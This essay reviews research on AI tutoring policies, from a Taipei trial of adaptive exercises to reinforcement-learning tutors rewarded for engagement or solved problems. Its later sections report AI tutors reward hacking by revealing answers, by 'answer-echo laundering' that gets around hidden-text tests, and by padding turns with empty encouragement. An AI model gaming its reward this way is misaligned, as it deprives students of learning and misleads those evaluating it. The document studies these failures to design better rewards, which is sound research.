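In 2025, 1,047 students at ten high schools enrolled in the course. Chung and colleagues randomly assigned half of them to exercises chosen by the policy and half to a fixed order from easy to hard within each module. Both groups had the same recorded lectures and the same chatbot, and everyone had to complete at least two medium, two hard and two very hard exercises per module. After about five months, the students sat a two-hour handwritten exam at school without digital devices, and hired graders marked it. The exam covered the whole course, so some of it tested material from about three months earlier, but Chung and colleagues did not test the students again later.

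Among the 770 students in the main analysis, those with adaptive exercises scored 0.15 SD (3.6 points) higher than the comparison group, which averaged about 32 points out of 100. The uncertainty is large, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.02 to 0.28 SD.

Chung and colleagues equate the gain with as much as six to nine months of schooling. They divided it by the 0.20–0.30 SD that students in strong school systems gain in a year. Chung told The Hechinger Report that the conversion was "not a perfect estimate". It probably overstates the result, because the yearly rates describe schooling in general, and beginners should improve much faster than that in a first programming course.

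The researchers left 277 students out of the analysis. Of these, 94 had no exam mark and 29 were in a classroom where graders or invigilators had flagged cheating. The researchers had announced both exclusions in a public plan. The other 154 were final-year students, who took a shortened course. Because of technical delays, the policy became active only a month after these students started, about halfway through their course. With them included, the gain falls to between 0.11 and 0.12 SD and is no longer statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Leaving them out makes sense if the question is how well a working policy teaches. A city deciding whether to buy such a system might prefer the lower figure, since it could face similar delays.

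The exclusions don't seem to have favoured either group, as they removed 26.7% of the comparison group and 26.2% of the adaptive group. By chance, more students in the adaptive group said they had joined to learn skills for the age of AI (44% against 32%). Adjusting for motivation, school and other background differences barely changed the result.

The researchers also randomly varied the chatbot's instructions among three teaching styles. In one, the chatbot asked students to explain their reasoning. In another, it stressed repeated practice with immediate feedback, and in the third, it acted as a fellow learner. The style made no detectable difference to exam marks or engagement. All three versions refused to give direct answers, so the comparison is weak evidence about chatbots that are allowed to give them.

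### Longer practice or harder exercises

Both groups completed almost the same number of exercises. According to The Hechinger Report, the adaptive group spent about three minutes longer on each one and practiced for about an hour per module, compared with half an hour or less in the other group.

Chung and colleagues used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the gain came through this extra effort. They estimated how much the adaptive sequence increased practice time, and how much exam marks rise with practice time among students with the same kind of sequence and similar backgrounds. Multiplying the two estimates gives the part of the gain that came through practice time, about 0.19 SD. This is more than the whole gain and leaves a direct effect of about −0.03 SD, indistinguishable from zero. When they used the number of attempts instead of time, the part that came through attempts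 was about 0.15 SD and the direct effect was again close to zero. Time and attempts are probably two measures of the same extra work, so their contributions can't be added.

Only the first step rests on random assignment, because nobody randomly assigned students to practise for longer. Conscientious students may practise longer and also revise more carefully for the exam, and the analysis would then attribute the effect of the revision to practice time. Chung and colleagues say their estimates are not necessarily causal. They calculated that a correlation of about 0.3 between the unmeasured influences on practice and those on exam marks would eliminate the indirect effect. Motivation alone could plausibly produce a correlation of that size.

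The adaptive group also had harder exercises on average, and harder exercises take longer, so what the researchers call engagement may partly reflect the difficulty of the exercises. In the model, a very hard exercise takes four times as many attempts as an easy one at the same level of skill. The gap in difficulty could be large. In the researchers' simulations, the adaptive policy averaged 2.7 on a scale from 0 (easy) to 3 (very hard), while the fixed sequence averaged 0.8 because nine of its 15 exercises were easy.

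To test whether harder exercises alone could explain the gain, Chung and colleagues went back to the pilot, where some students had received exercises of random difficulty. Across 28 students, one extra level of difficulty was associated with an exam score 0.42 SD higher (standard error 0.36), which is compatible with no effect but also with one much larger than the trial's. Their better argument comes from a second analysis of the same students, in which harder exercises helped those who already knew some Python but not beginners. If difficulty alone had produced the trial's gain, the experienced students should have gained most, but they gained almost nothing. The sample of 28 is too small to settle the question.

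The trial shows that the adaptive sequence beat a fixed sequence that got harder slowly, but a fixed sequence that got harder faster might have done as well. A cleaner test would give each comparison student a sequence that the policy had chosen for someone else. Both groups would then get equally hard exercises, but only one group would get exercises chosen for them individually.

The policy was not rewarded for time spent in the app, so the extra practice was a by-product rather than something it was trained to produce. Chung and colleagues note that the gain required no additional instruction time or work from teachers, but students spent roughly half an hour more on each module, or about five hours over the course. That extra time may be worthwhile for a gain of 3.6 points when a certificate depends on the mark.

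### Where earlier policies worked

By the end of 2018, researchers had published about 40 controlled experiments that compared a trained sequencing policy with another way of ordering the work. In 21 of them, a trained policy beat every alternative on some outcome, usually a test score or the time to mastery. In four, the policy helped only lower-performing students, and in another four it beat some alternatives but not others. Ten showed no difference, and in one the trained policy did worse.

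Trained policies succeeded most reliably on vocabulary and similar memory tasks, where they came out ahead in 11 of 14 experiments. Richard Atkinson's German course, published in 1972, shows how psychological theory helped. Its model classed each word as unlearned, temporarily learned and liable to be forgotten, or permanently learned. Atkinson valued only permanently learned words, as measured by a delayed test, and the policy always chose the word most likely to become permanently learned the next time it was shown. Students taught this way did 108% better than students who practised words in random order. Policies that used a simpler model without forgetting generally had no advantage, because nothing in that model favoured spacing out repetitions.

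Theory could even make up for missing data. The only trained policy that lost used Atkinson's model, and it lost to a schedule based on how quickly students responded. The schedule's designers had set its parameters by hand, without fitting them to students' records.

Policies that chose among topics that build on one another, as in school mathematics, had the worst record, and none of them beat every alternative. Learning one foreign word hardly affects learning the next, but a student's progress with fractions depends on much of what came before, and modelling that dependence requires far more data. Psychology also offers less guidance on the best order of topics than on the spacing of repetitions. Some of these policies looked good only when tested on the student model that had produced them.

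The overall count of successes also somewhat overstates how well the trained policies work. In about seven out of ten successful experiments, they were compared with random order or other policies with no record of working well. Random order is a reasonable baseline for vocabulary, where it happens to space out the repetitions, but no teacher would use it for algebra. Of the 15 experiments in classrooms, only three found a clear advantage for the trained policy, and four more found one for weaker students.

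The Taipei policy had several of the features associated with success. Its modules came in a fixed order, so the policy chose only among four levels of difficulty. The definition of suitable difficulty came from educational theory, and many of the students were new to the subject. The policy was compared with a fixed sequence designed by experts, which is a more realistic baseline than random order, although this sequence spent a long time on easy exercises. Chung and colleagues describe their trial as the first large, long-term one in schools to show a significant gain over such a sequence. Their survey of other trials includes a personalised learning platform in Belize, tested with about 1,900 children, which significantly improved English but not mathematics.

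### Which students gained

In Taipei, beginners gained 0.215 SD, while students with some prior Python gained almost nothing (0.008 SD). The researchers planned this comparison before the trial, so it is less likely to be a pattern found by searching through many groups. Even so, if the two groups benefited equally, a gap this large would appear by chance about 7% of the time. The gap between less selective schools (0.173 SD) and more selective ones (0.039 SD) is much weaker evidence, since one that large would appear by chance about a third of the time.

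The adaptive sequence didn't help experienced students improve, and an overly easy test is unlikely to be the reason. Average marks were around a third of the maximum, so these students had plenty of room to improve.

Other trained tutors have also helped weaker students most. Ruan, Nie and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Tutor Better Supported Lower Performers in a Math Task*, used deep RL to adapt the support children received while learning about volume in a story-based program. The children with the lowest initial scores benefited most in both studies. Slides published by Stanford HAI (2024) describe the work as a randomised trial. Shen (2019), in *Improving Learning & Reducing Time*, trained policies to decide whether a student should solve a problem or study a worked example. Compared with random choice, the policy improved the results of one type of student, while the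 others learned well either way.

Shen's result suggests that the choice of exercise matters more for beginners. This may be because a student who knows the basics can learn something from almost any exercise and can tell when one is a waste of time, while a beginner stuck on an unsuitable exercise may learn nothing. Similarly, psychologists have found that novices learn more from worked examples than from solving problems, and that the reverse is true for experienced students.

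Students who were new to Python were not necessarily struggling at school, however. The students in Taipei had volunteered for an optional course, and about 40% of those in the analysis had a parent with a master's degree or doctorate. The Hechinger Report points out that the system might not work as well with less motivated students who have fallen behind. Harder exercises might lead such students to stop rather than practise longer, and the trial's gain seems to have depended on longer practice.

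It is also uncertain how much of the benefit depends on choosing separately for each student. *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students* (2025) used records from a large online tutoring system to compare two trained policies for giving help. One gave everyone the help that worked best on average, and the other took individual students' characteristics into account. Across 7,548 possible pieces of help, tailoring the choice to the student significantly improved students' next attempts in three cases and their estimated ability in one. The paper concludes that improving the content of the help would probably do more than training more complex policies. Choosing help after a mistake differs from choosing the next exercise, and the fast and slow learners in Taipei may have needed different sequences. But if most of the gain came from moving everyone on from easy exercises sooner,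 a school could get it with a better fixed sequence and would not need to record its students' attempts and conversations.

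## Rewarding engagement, time on task and return visits

The students in Taipei practised for longer, although their tutoring policy was not rewarded for this, and the extra practice may explain most of their gain in marks. A developer might conclude that the policy should be rewarded directly for practice. A few lines of code can calculate such a reward from the tutor's records, for example a point for each reply or a point if the student comes back the next day.

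Such rewards arrive quickly and in large numbers. A tutor that receives a point for each reply can collect twenty in a single conversation. Because each point follows a particular teaching move, it is easier to work out which moves to reinforce.

Engagement is also worth money. According to Customer Experience Dive, only about 10% of Duolingo's monthly users pay for the app. The others bring in money by seeing advertisements or subscribing later, both of which require them to return.

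The measure a tutoring policy is rewarded for affects how it teaches. A reward for minutes favours an explanation that takes ten minutes to understand over one that takes five, while a reward for replies favours splitting one good question into several trivial ones. Different measures can also move in opposite directions. Someone who opens an app for one short lesson still counts as a daily user, so the number of daily users can rise while the average time per user falls. Apptopia's *AI threat to Duolingo overstated* estimates that average time per daily user fell by 13.1% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, while Duolingo's count of daily users rose by 23%. If both figures are right, total time in the app grew by about 7%.

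### Encouragement in a simulated classroom

In Olukola and Rahimi's simulated classroom, a policy favoured an engaging but useless move even when engagement was a minor part of its reward. The tutor taught 27 Python concepts and chose from eight teaching moves. The three simulated learners (struggling, average and advanced) differed in what they knew at the start and how fast they learned. For each reward, the researchers ran ten 150-step sessions with each learner, a total of 4,500 steps.

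One reward counted only engagement, and another counted only estimated mastery. A third gave 50% of the weight to mastery, 30% to engagement, and 20% to a score for whether the tutor's move suited the student's situation. By design, encouragement taught nothing, but it could raise engagement more than any other move.

| Teaching move | Engagement reward | Mixed reward | Mastery reward |
|---|---|---|---|
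| Encourage | 25.8% | 32.6% | 1.9% |
| Give a hint | 26.8% | 6.2% | 7.5% |
| Give an example | 20.6% | 30.0% | 11.0% |
| Explain simply | 16.6% | 13.0% | 27.3% |
| Explain in detail | 3.3% | 5.7% | 40.2% |
| Assess knowledge | 2.6% | 5.0% | 2.7% |
| Assign an exercise | 3.1% | 4.8% | 3.7% |
| Set a challenge | 1.3% | 2.8% | 5.7% |

Mastery had the largest weight in the mixed reward, yet the policy trained on it spent almost a third of its steps on encouragement. Olukola and Rahimi explain this by multiplying the weight on engagement by the largest possible rise in engagement, which gives 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 per encouragement. This leaves out their own scaling, which multiplies changes in engagement by 3 and changes in mastery by 100 before the weights apply. With the scaling, an encouragement earns up to

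0.3 × 3 × 0.8 = 0.72,

while a step that raises mastery of a concept by 0.01 earns

0.5 × 100 × 0.01 = 0.50.

Most steps taught less than that. Even the policy rewarded only for mastery raised average mastery across the 27 concepts by just 0.018 in 150 steps, or about 0.003 of one concept per step. Under the mixed reward, a gain of that size earns only 0.16 for mastery. But teaching moves can also raise engagement. A step that raised mastery by 0.01 and engagement by 0.25 would earn slightly more than an encouragement, which may be why the mixed-reward policy gave examples nearly as often as encouragement.

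A weight of 50% on mastery therefore means little by itself, because the weights apply to quantities in different units. With that weight, a teaching move that raises mastery by 0.01 and leaves engagement unchanged earns more than an encouragement only if the weight on engagement is below about 0.21. For an average mastery gain of 0.003, the weight on engagement must be below 0.07. In the simulation, confusion also slows learning, which lowers the limit further, and encouragement starts to earn more than teaching soonest for the struggling learner. Such a policy could easily give the most encouragement and the least teaching to the students who most need teaching.

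In the table, the mixed policy encouraged students more often than the policy rewarded for engagement alone. This is odd, because adding a reward for mastery should shift the policy from encouragement towards teaching. The score for suitable moves may have favoured encouragement, or the difference may be due to chance. In some sessions with another version of the tutor, a single move made up around 90% of the steps. About three such sessions out of thirty would be enough to produce the gap.

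The policy rewarded for engagement produced a fifth to two-fifths less mastery than the policy rewarded for mastery, depending on the learner. The absolute gains were tiny under every reward. No struggling learner reached the mastery threshold for any concept, even when the policy was rewarded for mastery.

The simulation assumes that encouragement teaches nothing, so it can't test whether encouragement helps real students. Olukola and Rahimi call this assumption a worst case and accept that well-timed encouragement may keep a struggling student working. Their simulated students can't benefit that way because each session lasts 150 steps whatever the tutor does. The simulation shows that a training algorithm will find an engaging move that teaches nothing if one exists. It doesn't show how common such moves are in real teaching, and neither does the finding that limiting what the policy may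 do reduced the problem in the simulation.

### A tutor trained on replies

*Learning Adaptive Tutor Policies for Conversational Language Learning via Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a Stanford course project by Bora, used 503 conversations from a live language-tutoring service. Students replied to 97.6% of follow-up questions and 98.3% of examples, but to 70.0% of messages that only praised them. These records suggest that rewarding a tutoring policy for replies would favor questions over praise.

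The comparison is observational. Tutors may praise students when an exchange is already ending, and "good job" doesn't call for an answer. A keyword rule labeled the moves, so some labels are probably wrong. Even so, the data give little support to the simulation's assumption that encouragement raises engagement most.

Bora's policies chose among eight teaching moves, and a language model was to write the message. The policy lost 1 point if the student didn't reply and earned 1 point if they did. It earned another 0.5 each when the reply reached 5, 15 and 30 words, and lost 0.25 if the reply was only one or two words. It also lost points if the conversation ended early. The policy therefore earned more for thirty words full of mistakes (2.5 points) than for a correct two-word answer (0.75).

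Reply length is a better proxy here than it would be in mathematics, because writing sentences is practice in a language course. But the reward ignored mistakes, and only 22 of the 10,222 tutor turns in the records counted as corrections. Students' replies to corrections averaged about 8 words, compared with 18 after a follow-up question. Replies of those lengths earn 1.5 and 2.0 points, so a policy considering only the next reply would score higher by asking a follow-up question than by correcting a mistake. Twenty-two cases are too few to establish that pattern or to teach a policy when a correction is worthwhile.

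Bora estimated from the records how much reward each policy would have earned, without deploying any of them. The human tutors in the records averaged 26.6 points. Two of the trained policies came close, at 24.3 and 24.7, and a third appeared to beat the tutors by 58%. Bora concluded that this third result was an estimation error. The policy differed from the tutors in only about 11% of its choices, and its estimated score rose steadily as Bora made it more likely to choose the moves it already chose most often. Some of those moves were rare in the records, so the estimates of their value were unreliable.

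A much simpler policy, which asked a follow-up question at every turn whatever the student had written, scored 26.2, almost the same as the human tutors. The reward therefore hardly distinguishes teaching a language from keeping the conversation going.

### Duolingo's reminders

Duolingo has used engagement as a reward on a far larger scale, but to choose reminders rather than teaching moves. The system, which Yancey and Settles described in 2020, is a bandit algorithm, a simple form of RL that repeatedly chooses from a set of options, observes the reward and gradually favours the options with the highest rewards. Duolingo's *Hi, it's Duo* explains that the options are ready-made notifications and the reward is a completed lesson. The company analysed about 200 million reminders from 34 days. The data Duolingo Research later released record whether each user responded within two hours.

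The engineers first had to separate the effect of a reminder from the habits of the people who received it. For example, among learners with a long streak (an unbroken run of days with a lesson), 62% might complete a lesson after reminder A, compared with 60% after other reminders. Among newcomers, 8% might complete a lesson after reminder B, compared with 5% after others. Reminder B makes more difference, even though reminder A has the higher success rate. Duolingo therefore compared each reminder only with others sent to the same type of learner.

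The engineers also found that reminders lose their effect with repetition, so the algorithm lowers the score of any reminder a learner has seen recently. The score then recovers according to the same forgetting curve that Duolingo uses to model how people learn words. Duolingo says the new system led more learners to complete lessons more often and brought back tens of thousands of new learners. According to Normcore Tech, the test's outcomes included the number of lessons completed and the share of users who returned after a given number of days, which measure practice rather than how much of the language anyone learned.

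Some reminders appeal to the fear of losing a streak. Deconstructor of Fun reproduces one in which a character says it would be "a bummer" to lose a streak of 36 days. In a 2026 campaign, learners could restore their longest-ever streak by completing three lessons, and Pulse 2.0 reports that 15.4 million did so. Nearly 8 million of them had no active streak when the campaign began. The restored streak could give these learners a reason to come back even though it no longer measured consecutive days of practice.

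Duolingo's *Shareholder letter Q1 2026* (2026) reports a new session at the end of each unit that stops learners from moving on until they have mastered the material. The company says the session also shows how well each unit teaches. Duolingo could lose some users this way, since a learner who is stuck may leave. In the same letter, the company says it judges engagement mainly by daily active users, and argues that better teaching can increase engagement over time. If that is right, rewarding engagement over several months might favour good teaching, but the two-hour window for judging a reminder is much too short to capture this effect.

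Researchers have also compared learners' use of the app with their scores on language tests. *The effectiveness of Duolingo in developing receptive and productive language knowledge* (Smith, Jiang and Peters, 2024) followed 48 learners of Spanish for three months. Two of the three authors worked at Duolingo. *The effects of frequency, duration, and intensity on L2 learning through Duolingo* (Sudina and Plonsky) studied 287 learners of Spanish or French. These learners chose how much to practise, so those who practised more may also have been more motivated. Neither study compared learners who received the bandit's reminders with learners who didn't, so neither can show how much people learn from a lesson that a reminder prompted.

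No published study has shown a deployed tutor increasing engagement at the expense of learning. To show this, researchers would need to randomly assign students to a tutor trained on engagement or one trained on another reward, then test both groups without the tutor's help. Companies have the data to study engagement but publish few experiments of this kind, so the lack of proven cases is only weak evidence that the problem is rare. The closest deployed example is an educational game studied by Lomas, Forlizzi and colleagues (2016) in *Interface design optimization as a multi-armed bandit problem*. They compared bandits with random assignment for choosing the game's design. The bandits found good designs efficiently, but the researchers concluded that people had to stay involved to make sure the system was optimising the right metric.

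### When students don't use the tutor

The best argument for caring about engagement is that students often don't use the tutors available to them. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, studied this problem in 18 Tennessee middle schools over two school years. They randomly chose which grades would use Khan Academy, an online practice platform, in their daily remedial mathematics sessions. It included Khanmigo, a chatbot that gives hints and asks questions but withholds answers. The other grades kept their usual lessons, often with other practice software. The trial didn't involve a policy trained on engagement.

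Students in the Khan Academy grades practised for about 30 minutes a week and gained about 0.06 SD more over a school year (standard error 0.035). The gain per hour was similar to earlier estimates for Khan Academy without the chatbot. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan prefers a figure of 0.14 SD for a full year of active participation. Oreopoulos and Low obtained it by dividing the second-year gain of 0.084 SD by about 0.6, the share of the time that students were still in the remedial program. The figure is too high if students who left the program kept some of the benefit.

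In the second year, 96% of students sent Khanmigo at least one message, but the median student used it on only a third of practice days and in 17% of the exercise sessions that included a mistake. After Khan Academy changed the chat window to open by default in late January 2026, Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often students sent messages. Chalkbeat quotes Oreopoulos as saying that the technology is ready for "a keen, engaged student", but that most students don't use it that way.

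LA School Report describes a Stanford study of an AI tutoring program in two districts. Students were supposed to complete two 30-minute sessions a week but averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in the other. Even an excellent tutor would have little effect at that level of use, and a reward that didn't account for participation could miss the main problem.

The messages to Khanmigo also show why the number of messages would be a poor reward. About 39% were bare answers to the chatbot's own questions, and 24% were clicks on suggested prompts. Low-effort messages such as "idk" made up 13%, and 9% had nothing to do with the mathematics. Only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. A policy rewarded per message would get the same reward for a student's request for a joke as for a student's explanation of an error. Bare answers can be useful, since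 Khanmigo's questions invite them, but a count of messages doesn't distinguish a thoughtful answer from a guess.

Skills mastered predicted students' progress better than chats or minutes of practice did. Among students using Khan Academy, each additional skill mastered per week was associated with a test score 0.015 SD higher at the end of term. A weekly chat was associated with a score only 0.006 SD higher, and this difference fell to about zero once Oreopoulos and Low accounted for skills mastered. Minutes of practice also added no predictive value beyond skills mastered. Chatting may still have helped, because if a chat helped a student master a skill, accounting for skills would remove that benefit from the estimate. The students who mastered more skills may also have differed in other ways.

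Experiments that deliberately increased use provide stronger evidence. Oreopoulos and Low cite a trial in which human tutors encouraged students in American elementary schools to use a literacy platform. Use increased but achievement did not. In a separate experiment, Oreopoulos and colleagues varied whether students in a single class had to consult an AI tutor after a mistake. The AI's help improved accuracy on the next question, but its effect on a short test a week later was small and uncertain.

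### Engagement as a condition and as a measure

Engagement is a condition of learning because a student has to spend some time and attention on the material. It is a poor measure of learning because the amount a student learns also depends on what happens during that time. In simplified form,

learning = hours of practice × learning per hour.

A reward for hours of practice ignores how much the student learns per hour. Suppose a student practises for 20 hours a year and gains 0.007 SD per hour, close to Oreopoulos and Low's estimate, for a total gain of 0.14 SD. If a new policy kept the student practising for 25 hours but reduced the gain per hour to 0.005 SD, the total would fall to 0.125 SD. The policy would earn a quarter more reward even though the student spent five more hours practising and learned less.

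Rewarding engagement is more dangerous when the reward shapes the lesson itself than when it shapes only the invitation to it. Duolingo's bandit chooses which reminder to send, and the lesson is the same whichever reminder the learner receives, so the reward can change how often people practise but does not directly influence how the lesson teaches. A conversational tutor rewarded for replies has far more ways to raise its reward, because it controls the questions, explanations and corrections. Reminders can still take more of a learner's time than the learner would choose to give, or change what the learner wants.

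A developer can take engagement into account without rewarding every extra minute. The reward could depend on the skills a student masters over a term, with a student who stops early counted as learning nothing after that point. This would reward the policy for keeping a discouraged student working, but not for stretching a ten-minute exercise to twenty. Teachers and parents can also do much to get students to take part. The SCALE Initiative's *AI Tutoring is Not a Monolith*, a Stanford brief from August 2026, concludes that how well AI-led tutoring works depends as much on how teachers or parents integrate it as on the quality of the software.

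Another drawback of rewarding return visits is that some students stop for good reasons. A learner who wanted enough Spanish for a holiday may reach that level and delete the app. In the records, this learner looks the same as one who gave up in frustration, and the reward would count both as failures.

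## Training conversational tutors on solved problems

Rewarding a conversational tutor for solved problems avoids one fault of rewarding minutes of use or number of replies, because idle chat earns nothing unless the student reaches the right answer. The reward is also easy to compute. In mathematics, a program can immediately check a final answer against the reference solution, without a teacher or a separate test. But the tutor can also earn the reward by telling the student the answer.

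Human teachers face a version of this problem whenever a student is stuck. In 2007 the learning researchers Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven called it the assistance dilemma: a student given too little help makes no progress, but a tutor who helps too much does the work and leaves the student learning little. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) reviews earlier research on the timing of help. In that research, tutors' explanations worked best after a student had got stuck. Confusion could benefit learning if the student resolved it, but it did harm when it lasted long enough to become frustration or boredom. A tutor that always explains, or never does, will therefore fail some students.

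Language models start out strongly inclined to give the answer, because they learn from text in which answers usually follow questions. Macina and colleagues point out that training on preferences between single replies also favours immediate help over a question whose benefit comes several turns later.

### Scoring the answer and the teaching

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues tried to train this habit out of a small language model with 7 billion parameters, using a method that later work calls TutorRL. The student was another language model, whose parameters stayed fixed. It could solve about a quarter of the problems without help, and the tutor could solve only about two-thirds of them.

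For each problem, the tutor and the student held eight dialogues of at most 16 turns. On some problems the student opened with an attempt, and on the others the tutor opened. After each dialogue, the student wrote eight final solutions with the whole conversation in view. The solve rate, r_sol, is the share of right answers.

A third language model judged the teaching. One set of instructions told it to reject dialogues in which the tutor revealed too much too early. Another told it to reject tutors that wrote long messages, dominated the conversation or sounded unnatural. The judge assessed each dialogue twice under each set of instructions. The teaching score, r_ped, is 1 if all four verdicts are favourable and 0 otherwise. Apart from some small terms for formatting and length, the reward is

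r = r_sol + (r_ped − 1)λ.

The reward for a dialogue is its solve rate, minus a penalty λ if the dialogue is rejected. The researchers choose λ, which sets how many right answers they will give up to stop the tutor from telling students the answer. A training run took about two days and cost roughly $400, so they could train a separate tutor for each of several values of λ.

### How large the penalty has to be

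Suppose the solve rate is 0.9 when the tutor tells the student the answer and 0.6 when it guides the student. With a penalty of λ for telling, the reward is 0.9 − λ for telling and 0.6 for guiding, so telling has the higher reward whenever λ is below 0.3.

That threshold assumes the judge makes no mistakes. If the judge catches only three out of four handovers, telling earns 0.9 − 0.75λ on average, and the threshold rises to 0.4. If the judge also wrongly rejects 15% of guided dialogues, guiding earns 0.6 − 0.15λ, and the threshold rises to 0.5.

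The threshold also varies between problems. If a problem is so hard that guiding leads to a solve rate of only 0.2, λ would have to be above 0.7 for the reward to favour guiding, even with a perfect judge. With λ at 0.5, the reward would therefore favour guiding students who are close to a solution and telling the answer to those furthest from one.

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues tested their tutors on 500 new problems, using a judge from a different model family to count the handovers.

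| Penalty λ | Rise in the student's solve rate (percentage points) | Dialogues with answer handover |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

Without a penalty, the tutor revealed the answer in 89.5% of dialogues, three times as often as before training. The researchers had instructed it never to do so, but the reward outweighed the instruction. The tutor raised the solve rate by doing the student's work, which is a clear case of reward hacking. In one dialogue, it solved an equation case by case and gave the result before the student had written anything. Tutors trained with a low penalty also left students with only trivial arithmetic, such as adding 2 and 3.

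A penalty of 0.5 removed most of the handovers and lowered the solve rate by about 5 percentage points. Above that, the trade-off isn't smooth. The tutor with λ at 1.25 did better on both measures than the one with λ at 1.0, which the formula gives no reason to expect. Chance differences between training runs probably explain this, so the exact figures for neighbouring values deserve little weight.

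In the table, raising λ from 0 to 1.5 eliminated 84 handovers per 100 dialogues and lowered the solve rate by 15 points, which suggests that each handover added roughly 0.18 solved problems on average. A penalty of 0.5 is well above that average, yet a quarter of dialogues still contained a handover. This may be partly because telling helps more than average on hard problems, and partly because the training judge missed some handovers.

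Training improved both sides of the trade-off between raising the solve rate and withholding answers. With λ at 1.5, the student gained almost twice as much as with the untrained tutor, and the tutor handed over answers less than a fifth as often. Withholding answers alone was not enough to produce gains this large. A version rewarded only for the judge's approval had a handover rate of 3.4%, but it raised the solve rate by 7.6 points, less than the untrained tutor did. LearnLM 2.0 Flash, a Google model adapted for teaching, had a handover rate of 0.9% and raised the solve rate by 4.3 points.

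Neither set of judging instructions covered whether the mathematics was right. The paper's example of good guidance, from the tutor with λ at 0.75, ends with a wrong answer. In the problem, someone presses the square-root key by mistake instead of the square key and gets 9. The number they entered was therefore 81, and the correct key would have given 81², or 6,561. The tutor led the student to 81, stated that this was the final answer, added that "we're not giving the answer away", and then congratulated the student for repeating it. The solve rate after such a dialogue would have been low, but the instructions did not require the judge to object.

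Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues also tried a stricter rule, under which a rejected dialogue gets a reward of −λ whatever the solve rate, so a handover that the judge catches never increases the reward, however hard the problem is. With λ at 1, the solve rate rose by 12.6 points and the handover rate was 5.3%. With a version that could reason privately before each reply, the solve rate rose by 20.5 points and the handover rate was 6.9%.

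### The same shortcut in other subjects

The shortcut also appears outside mathematics. In *ClinTutor-R1*, He, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a tutor to lead simulated groups of medical students through a case. In early experiments, the reward depended heavily on whether the group eventually reached the correct diagnosis, and the tutor learned to reveal it prematurely, which the researchers called the "spoiler shortcut". They replaced the reward with a more detailed one that also scores the questioning, so a reply that gives the diagnosis away gets a poor teaching score even when the diagnosis is right.

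Penalizing a tutor for telling doesn't always help. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Direct Answering*, trained a tutor for Chinese primary-school science to ask questions that would lead children to a concept such as photosynthesis. One version lost reward for using the key terms before the child did, and another had no such penalty. The version with the penalty gave away key terms in 23.3% of test dialogues, compared with 13.3% for the version without it. It also less often guided the simulated child to the concept without giving away a term, doing so in 43.3% of dialogues compared with 63.3%.

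Wang and colleagues suggest that the penalty suppressed scientific vocabulary in general, including words the tutor needed for good hints. But they tested only 30 questions, so the difference in giveaways is seven dialogues against four. They also rewarded the tutor for questions that demanded more thought and for wording likely to keep a child curious, not for whether the child reached the answer, so the tutor had little to gain from telling the child the answer. The result is therefore weak evidence against using a penalty in a system like TutorRL, where telling earns a large reward.

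### Testing on a new problem with the tutor's words hidden

In October 2026, Macina and colleagues, including two of the TutorRL researchers, proposed changing the test instead of balancing it against a penalty. In TutorRL, the student is tested on the tutored problem and can still read everything the tutor wrote, so if the tutor states the solution, the student can copy it. The new method, EDUARDO, changes the test in two ways and adds two pass-or-fail conditions.

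The first change is a near-transfer test. The researchers had a language model rewrite each problem with new numbers or a new story but the same solution method. If the tutor and student discuss the sum of the prime factors of 85,085, which is 53, the student must then find the sum of the prime factors of 34,034, which is 50. The researchers prepared 8,671 such pairs and kept a rewritten problem only if the language model reached the expected answer when solving it afresh.

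The second change replaces each of the tutor's messages with the word "hidden" in the conversation the student sees at test time. Only the student's own messages remain, so to raise the score, the tutor has to get the student to write down reasoning that also works on the new problem.

The student attempts the new problem 16 times without any tutoring and 16 times after the dialogue. If p_pre and p_post are the shares of right answers, the gain is

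(p_post − p_pre) ÷ (1 − p_pre) when p_post is higher than p_pre, and

p_post − p_pre otherwise.

A student who improves from 4 to 10 right answers out of 16 has a gain of 0.5, and so does one who improves from 12 to 14. Each extra right answer therefore counts for more when the student could already solve most versions of the problem. A student who falls from 4 right answers to 2 has a gain of −0.125.

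Long messages reduce a positive gain. If every message from the tutor is 300 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), twice the allowance, the gain is halved. *PEARL* (2026), which describes another method for training tutors to teach by questioning, penalises the number of turns instead. Both rules discourage length, unlike rewards for engagement, which encourage longer conversations. But penalising turns risks encouraging the tutor to tell the student the answer, because that usually ends a conversation sooner than guiding does.

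The two conditions, which Macina and colleagues call gates, concern correctness and handover. A language model checks each dialogue three times for each gate, and the majority decides. The tutor fails the first gate if it makes a mathematical mistake or leaves a student's mistake uncorrected, as in the calculator example. It fails the second if it states the answer before the student has, names the key method before the student has made any attempt, or sets out the whole solution except the arithmetic. Phrasing the key step as a question does not prevent a failure. The tutor may name the method after an attempt, and may demonstrate an idea on a different example at any time. A dialogue that fails either gate earns −0.2, regardless of the gain.

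This definition of handover is stricter than the one in TutorRL. Macina and colleagues applied it with a different judge and found handovers in 83% of dialogues with a TutorRL tutor, and in 93% with the model it was trained from. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues had reported a rate of 29.3% for that starting model. The test conditions also differed, but a gap this large means handover rates from different papers can't be compared directly.

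During development, some tutors still got around the hidden words by telling the student the answer and asking the student to repeat it, which moved the tutor's words into a turn that stayed visible. The researchers call this "answer-echo laundering". The correctness gate therefore also rejects a tutor that asks the student to repeat what the tutor has just supplied. Other tutors filled turns with empty talk and collected reward for progress the student made without their help.

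### Why handover survived the new test

To find out what each part contributed, Macina and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model four times, once with the full method and three times with a different part removed. They tested the resulting tutors on 494 new problems. The last column of the table gives the share of cases in which a separate scoring model scored the tutor's reply higher than a human teacher's reply at the same point in a recorded dialogue.

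| Training | Simulated gain | Dialogues with answer handover | Preferred to the human teacher's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.25 | 31% | 78% |
| Without the gates | 0.23 | 61% | 65% |
| Without near transfer | 0.23 | 47% | 56% |
| Without hiding the tutor's words | 0.24 | 13% | 65% |

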